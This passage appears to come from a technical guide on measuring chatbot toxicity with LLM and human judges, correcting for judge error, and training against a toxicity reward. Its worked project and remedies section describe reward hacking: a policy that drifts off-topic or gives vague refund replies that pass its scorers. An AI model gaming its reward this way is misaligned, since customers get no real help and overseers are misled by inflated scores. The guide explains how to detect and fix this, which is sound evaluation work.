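Here $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For the ten judges it was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been fewer than one.

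Using another company's model is therefore not enough. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models than with one another. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of just three leading models was slightly more accurate than a vote of the mixed panel, because the small models made too many errors for their independence to help much.

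For toxicity, the most useful second scorer is one whose labels come from different annotators, texts and instructions. Detoxify is a poor check on Perspective because both were trained on Jigsaw's data. A language model given a written policy is a better choice, but its scores also need checking against human judgments. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models used as judges chose the more flattering of two replies about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

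### Blind ratings and rare failures

After training, raters should see replies from the starting model and the finished policy in random order, with the prompts but without scores or model names. They judge whether each reply is toxic and whether it answers the customer. Three raters judge each reply to measure how much they agree.

Suppose raters find nothing toxic in 300 random replies from the finished policy. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, so the designer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When raters find nothing toxic in $n$ replies, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 1,000 toxic replies in every 100,000. If raters notice only 80% of toxic replies, the limit from 300 replies rises to about 1.2%.

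A random sample contains few toxic replies, so the designer should also have raters read the replies that the model scores as most toxic and least toxic. Raters can find false alarms in the first group and missed toxicity in the second. To estimate the overall rate, the designer has to weight each group by its share of all replies.

| Group | Share of all replies | Rated | Toxic | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
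| Highest toxicity scores | 5% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All others | 95% | 200 | 2 | 1% |

Counting all 300 ratings equally would give 10.7%. The correct estimate is $0.05\times 30\% + 0.95\times 1\%$, or about 2.5%.

### Correcting for a judge's known errors

People can't read every reply, so a designer may have a language model judge thousands and then correct the result. Let $\theta$ be the true share of toxic replies, $s$ the share of toxic replies that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share $p = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$ of all replies. Solving for the true share gives

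$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models.

Suppose a judge flags 5% of 10,000 replies. On replies that people have labelled, it flags 80% of the toxic ones and 3% of the harmless ones. The corrected estimate of the toxicity rate is $(0.05-0.03)/(0.80-0.03)$, or 2.6%, about half the 5% flagged.

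The correction adds uncertainty because $s$ and $f$ are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate, where $n$ is the number of replies judged and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of toxic and harmless replies with human labels:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

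With 200 labels of each kind, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 5.6%, even though the judge scored 10,000 replies. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the last term, the judge's false alarms. Labelling 2,000 harmless replies instead of 200 narrows the interval to 1.5–3.7%.

The designer could instead have used those 2,200 human labels on a random sample of the policy's replies. That would give a narrower interval, from 1.9% to 3.3%, without a judge. Lee and colleagues calculate when a judge is worth using, given a fixed number of human labels. If the judge is right on 95% of toxic replies and 95% of harmless ones, the corrected estimate has a lower variance than direct human rating only if at least 6% of replies are toxic. If the judge is right on 99% of each, that threshold falls to about 1%. Direct human rating is therefore often the better choice for a policy that is rarely toxic.

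A designer who wants to show that the rate of toxic replies is below some limit can use the test in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which was tried on Jigsaw's toxic comments, among other data. For a limit of 5%, the test starts from a threshold of 6.85%, the share the judge in the example would flag if exactly 5% of replies were toxic. It then lowers the threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With 200 toxic and 200 harmless labels, the threshold is 4.9%, so a policy with 5% of its replies flagged narrowly fails. With 2,000 harmless labels, the threshold is 6.1%, and the policy passes. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations become less precise when failures are rare or there are very few human labels.

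When human labels are scarce, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a range that the labels make plausible. It also estimates the rates separately for replies on which the judge is more and less confident, then weights the results. This version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested.

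All these corrections need error rates that apply to the policy being tested. Lee and colleagues show that their formula still works when the share of toxic replies changes, as long as $s$ and $f$ stay the same. Training against a toxicity score can easily break that condition, because most of the toxic replies that remain may be ones that scorers miss. If $s$ fell from 80% to 40% in the example, the same flagged share would mean that 5.4% of replies were toxic.

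Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how far off a correction can be when it is reused across models. On biology questions, one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another. When one judge's results were corrected using the same error rates for both models, the more accurate model appeared to be 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded any lead. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting $s-f$ with its uncertainty, since a value near zero makes the correction unstable.

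*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. This is another reason to measure each pairing of model and judge.

### One project from start to finish

Suppose the shop wants its chatbot to stop insulting angry customers. It plans to use a forum-comment classifier's probability of "non-toxic" as the reward, with $\beta = 0.1$.

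In the checks before training, the classifier orders 137 of 150 pairs correctly, and 10 of the 13 errors involve calm contempt. Identity terms change the reward by 0.02 on average, within the tolerance of 0.07. The classifier also misjudges quoted insults, giving "Calling customers idiots is unacceptable" a reward of only 0.35. In the control set, the text about tulips gets 0.999 and the refund answer gets 0.97, so the reward doesn't measure relevance.

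The team runs the rehearsal anyway to see how much this matters. People rate 200 selected replies at each value of n.

| n | Toxic | Answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 16 | 1% | 81% |
| 256 | 1% | 62% |

Selection beyond n = 16 does not measurably reduce toxicity further, and it discards many useful answers. The team collects new labels for contempt and quoted insults, retrains the classifier and adds a reward for relevance. In a second rehearsal, 85% of the replies at n = 256 answer the question.

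During training, the team tests the model on 400 prompts after every 5% of the run. The relevance scorer passes 86% of replies at the halfway point, then 83% and 79% at the next two checks. The 7-point decline is more than twice its standard error of about 2.7 points, so the team's rule requires stopping the run. Many of the highest-scoring replies now say "our team is looking into your refund" and give no date. The relevance scorer had accepted this phrase at first because it mentions the refund. The team goes back to the version saved at the halfway point.

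After training, raters who don't know which model wrote each reply find 12 toxic replies among 300 from the starting model (4%) and 3 among 300 from the finished policy (1%). The 95% interval for the policy's rate is about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the team can't claim that fewer than 1 in 100 of its replies are toxic. The share of replies that answer the question is 84% for the starting model and 85% for the policy. The team also reads the 100 replies that the classifier rated least toxic and finds 2 that are condescending, so the classifier still misses some contempt. The team can claim a real reduction in toxicity without a large loss of relevance.

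### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on which failure the checks revealed. Any change to the reward gives the policy a new target, so the designer has to rerun the control set and the rehearsal.

**New labels** help with mismeasurement if the instructions were sound, and with extrapolation if the labelled texts come from the optimised policy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which they collected labels on the latest policy's replies, trained a new reward model and trained a policy against it. The labels came from a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of from humans, and the policy had only 410 million parameters.

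Pooling the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest ones. Over-optimisation decreased, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Starting each new policy from the original model was most robust, because policies that continued from an earlier one often failed to recover from its faults.

Huang and colleagues update the reward model during training with information from the policy's internal activations, so they don't need new labels. Their method raised the win rate on summaries by 6.3%. But each update treats the reply with the highest current score as the better one, so it provides no information that could correct a reward model that scores toxicity incorrectly.

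**A relevance reward** directly counters drifting off topic, and a general preference model can provide one. The best model in Malik and colleagues' ranking picked the on-topic reply from four candidates 98.4% of the time, against 25% by chance. That model may also introduce new faults, such as favoring vague replies, which Bharadwaj and colleagues found in other preference models.

**A constraint** can replace the weighted sum of toxicity and relevance. In a weighted sum, each reduction in the toxicity score earns the same reward whether 10% of replies are toxic or 0.1%. With a constraint, the designer maximises relevance while keeping average toxicity below a limit $\tau$:

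$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[q] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[t]\le\tau$$

$q$ is the relevance score and $t$ the toxicity score. The software usually enforces the limit with an adjustable penalty $\lambda$ on toxicity. It raises $\lambda$ while average toxicity is above the limit and lowers $\lambda$ while the average is below it, though never below zero. When the average stays well below the limit, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the policy gets no extra reward for blander replies. However, a low average can hide a few very abusive replies, and the constraint still depends on the scorer's accuracy.

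**A bounded reward** limits how much one overrated text can gain. For toxicity, a cap below the score's natural limit of 1 is more useful than that limit alone. If raters can't tell replies scored 0.97 from replies scored 0.999, the designer can give every reply above 0.97 the same reward, so the reply about tulips no longer earns more than the one that answers the refund question. The cap adds almost no computation. It removes the incentive to change the subject but adds no incentive to answer, and contemptuous replies that already score above the cap still get the full reward.

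**An ensemble** scores each reply with several reward models and uses the average or, more cautiously, the lowest reward. This helps on unfamiliar text when the models make different errors, because the lowest reward is high only if every model scores the reply highly. *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection as partial. Scoring with five models takes about five times as much compute as scoring with one. Models trained on the same forum comments may all fail to detect the same sneer, and models that measure only toxicity will all give a high reward to a harmless reply that is off-topic.
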